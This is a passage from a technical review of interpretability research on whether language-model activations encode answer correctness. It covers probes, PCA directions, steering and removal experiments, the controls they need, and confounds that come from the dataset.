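A transfer result is easier to interpret next to the score of the same method trained on the new data. In Qwen3-Coder, LAT fitted on LiveCodeBench scored 0.844 there and 0.580 on BigCodeBench. Most of this fall comes from BigCodeBench being the harder benchmark, since LAT fitted on BigCodeBench scored only 0.590 there. Transfer the other way lost more, with LAT fitted on BigCodeBench scoring 0.731 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.844 for LAT fitted on LiveCodeBench.

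In Qwen3-Coder, LAT's score barely fell when the programming language changed, while the labelled probe's score fell by 0.088. PCA may have helped by ignoring small language-specific differences that the probe used. The advantage did not carry over to gpt-oss, where LAT's score fell by 0.094 and ended below that of the model's own confidence.

Much of the signal that transferred was problem difficulty. When Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem in a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64, far below most of the pooled scores. A probe using Qwen3-Coder's activation from before the model wrote any code scored 0.891 overall but only 0.514 within problems.

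EigenScore has no fitted direction that could fail on new data, but it was barely better than chance at predicting which LiveCodeBench problems Qwen3-Coder would mostly solve, with a score of 0.504.

### Steering and removing a direction

A direction can predict correctness without having any effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model is running. In steering, they add a multiple of a unit vector v to an activation h:

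h′ = h + αv.

In removal, they delete the variation along v and leave the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h − [vᵀ(h − μ)]v,

where μ is the average activation. Some studies omit μ and delete everything along v.

Any large change to an activation can damage the output, so the researcher should compare the result with changes along random directions. For steering, these should be random unit vectors with the same α. Removing a random direction is usually too mild a control, because removing v changes the activation by an average squared distance equal to the variance along v. If PC1 holds 20% of the variance in 4,096 dimensions, removing it moves the activations about 29 times as far as removing a typical random direction. A fairer control would scale up the random change or remove another component with similar variance.

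Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along a correctness direction computed from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. The error rate was 0.56 without steering, 0.61 at one extreme of steering strength and 0.52 at the other. Steering along a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point across the same range. In six models, the learned direction shifted the error rate by 2.8 to 10.0 points between the extremes. Random directions shifted it by up to 3.1 points, so the smallest learned effect is not convincing alone. The marking script only compared words with the reference answers, so some of the effect could also come from changes in wording.

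Cho and colleagues removed the direction from the activations they gave to a probe, and the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.5. This does not show that the model needs the direction, because removing one suitable direction is enough in theory to reduce any two-class linear probe to chance. To test that, a researcher has to remove the direction while the model generates and measure the effect on its answers.

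### Medical questions and school mathematics

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested whether steering can correct errors that a probe can detect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each medical exam question ten times. If at least 60% of the attempts at a question were right, Liu labelled the long wrong attempts "overthinking", because the model could usually answer that question.

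A labelled probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. This is a weak signal, since always guessing the more common class gives 66.7%. The 71.6% appears as balanced accuracy in the abstract, but the balanced accuracy in the body of the paper is 62.3%. A different probe separated overthinking from correct answers more clearly, with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed steering on 1,273 new questions, varying the direction, layer and strength. The table shows some of the results, along with those for removal and a learned intervention.

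| Change to the activations | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Steer along the direction for the detected type of error | −0.2 |
| Steer at three layers | +0.2 |
| Steer at five layers | −1.6 |
| Steer with directions from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Steer along the direction shared by all error types | −12.1 |
| Remove the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Remove random directions | +0.3 on average |
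| Apply a small trained neural network | +2.8 |

Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined in detail, so the failure was not due to steering having no effect. The same code worked in a control experiment on refusals. Liu thinks that the overthinking direction overlaps with the computation the model needs for the task. As evidence, 88% of the contrast between correct and incorrect answers was common to all the error types, and removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy. But Liu compared this removal with only ten random ones, which probably moved the activations much less.

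The results don't rule out a small benefit. For the first row of the table, the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu calculates that if steering added 2.5 points or more, the chance of seeing all 29 results near zero would be below one in 10¹⁵. That probability seems far too low, because the tests use the same questions and related directions, so their errors are not independent.

Sun and colleagues had some success with a method that adapts to each solution. It has four steps.

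1. Record activations just before each step marker in correct GSM8K solutions, and use PCA to reduce them to a few dimensions.
2. Compute the average position and typical spread for each step.
3. While the model solves a new problem, measure how far its activations are from the average for the current step.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, move the activation towards the average along the leading components.

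Accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on problems the model had originally answered in six steps, and from 67.69% to 75.38% on those it had answered in seven. It hardly changed on shorter problems. These percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65. If nothing changed on the other problems, the gain over the full test set of 1,319 would be about 1.4 percentage points. An effect of that size would fall within Liu's interval, so the two studies conflict less than their main results suggest.

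Liu's fixed steering adds the same vector whether or not an activation is already in a good position, while Sun and colleagues move an activation only when it has strayed, and towards a specific target. This could explain why Sun and colleagues' method left at least 97% of the correct answers unharmed. However, Liu also tried steering only when a probe detected a problem, and found no significant improvement on 300 questions.

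The gain may not come from correctness. Most GSM8K solutions are correct, so the average correct activation is probably close to the average of all activations. Pulling unusual activations back towards normal might help regardless of why they were unusual. Repeating the experiment with the average activation of all solutions, and with random changes of the same size, would test this.

### How interventions can mislead

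An intervention can succeed by using a route through the model that is normally inactive. Campos and colleagues cite this as a known problem with copying part of one activation into another, and a small example shows how it happens. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors. Right and wrong answers differ along a, but later layers ignore it. Later layers respond to b, but it has the same value for all answers. Now take

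v = (a + b)/√2.

This direction separates right from wrong answers because it contains a. If two activations differ by δa, copying the part along v from one to the other changes the activation by

(vᵀδa)v = δ(a + b)/2.

The change includes δb/2, which affects the output even though b does not normally vary with correctness. Random directions would rarely have this effect, so using them as a control would make v look even more convincing. A warning sign is that the intervention moves the activation somewhere ordinary text never does, in this case along b.

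Directions can also control a model's verdict without indicating whether it is correct. Campos and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn a small set of directions that control a model's "Yes" or "No" verdict on a program. In three layers of gpt-oss, copying an activation's values along these directions from one example to another transferred the verdict 91% to 95% of the time. But a probe using only these directions predicted whether the verdict was correct with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than a probe on random directions.

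A failed intervention is just as hard to interpret as a successful one. The researcher may have changed the wrong layer or token, or later layers may have compensated using another copy of the information. The best direction for reading a property may also differ from the best one for changing it. Liu's small neural network did better than fixed steering, which suggests that the steering method caused some of the failure.

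A more basic reason to expect steering to fail is that detecting a wrong answer does not supply the right one. If a model has a direction for "this answer is correct", steering along it could raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Whether answers improve is therefore a poor test of whether the direction represents correctness. A more direct test would give the model a finished answer and check whether steering changes whether the model labels it correct. Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment, which moved the model's output towards "TRUE", was closer to this.

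A direction may be useful for detecting errors even if intervening on it fails to correct them. Liu's correctness probe had an AUROC of only 0.610 on the test questions, but discarding the 40% of answers it scored lowest raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

### Structure that comes from the data

The model computes its activations from text, so patterns in the text can reappear in the activations. If a dataset contains questions about history and chemistry, PCA on word counts would separate them without any language model. A network with random weights would probably preserve some of the same pattern. A principal component of the activations may therefore reflect the dataset and provide no information about how the model works.

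Some published results are open to this objection. Sun and colleagues identified the activation before "Step 1" with over 99% accuracy at every layer. But this activation comes from the end of the prompt, where the text is the same for every problem, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning. Their evidence for later steps is better, because probes trained on marked steps also identified the corresponding steps in solutions with no fixed format. Accuracy was between 83% and 88% for steps two to five.

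One reply is that the wording of a statement usually doesn't reveal whether it is true, as with "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". A component that separates such statements for new cities must therefore draw on what the model learned in training. This reply depends on how well the researcher balanced the dataset. In Cho and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, a labelled probe scored 0.59 at the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 in the middle of the model. The first-layer score probably reflects cues in the wording. The rise suggests that later computation adds much more, although later layers could also be combining surface cues in more complex ways.

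A more direct test is to run the same analysis on a representation from outside the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on question embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text produced by a separate OpenAI model. On new trivia questions, the best of these classifiers predicted the studied models' success slightly better than directions from the models' own activations did. This supports the objection for data similar to the training set. On questions about cities, birth years and simple sums, the activation directions did much better, which is good evidence that they contained information the embeddings either lacked or did not represent in a way that transferred to these questions.

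Intervening on a pattern is another way to test whether it merely reflects the dataset, because changing such a pattern should have no special effect on the model's output. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the controls rule out the possibility that the intervention activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use or damaged the model in general.

A component can also reflect both the data and the model's computation. Topic, format and difficulty are useful for predicting text, so a model may represent all three and use them to choose its next word. A component that follows difficulty is good enough for flagging likely errors, provided it does so better than a text-based measure that takes less compute. But the claim that a model represents the correctness of its own answers requires evidence specific to that model. One test would be to take questions that two models answer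 with different success and check whether each model's activations predict its own errors better than the other model's errors. If they predict both equally well, the component probably reflects properties of the questions.
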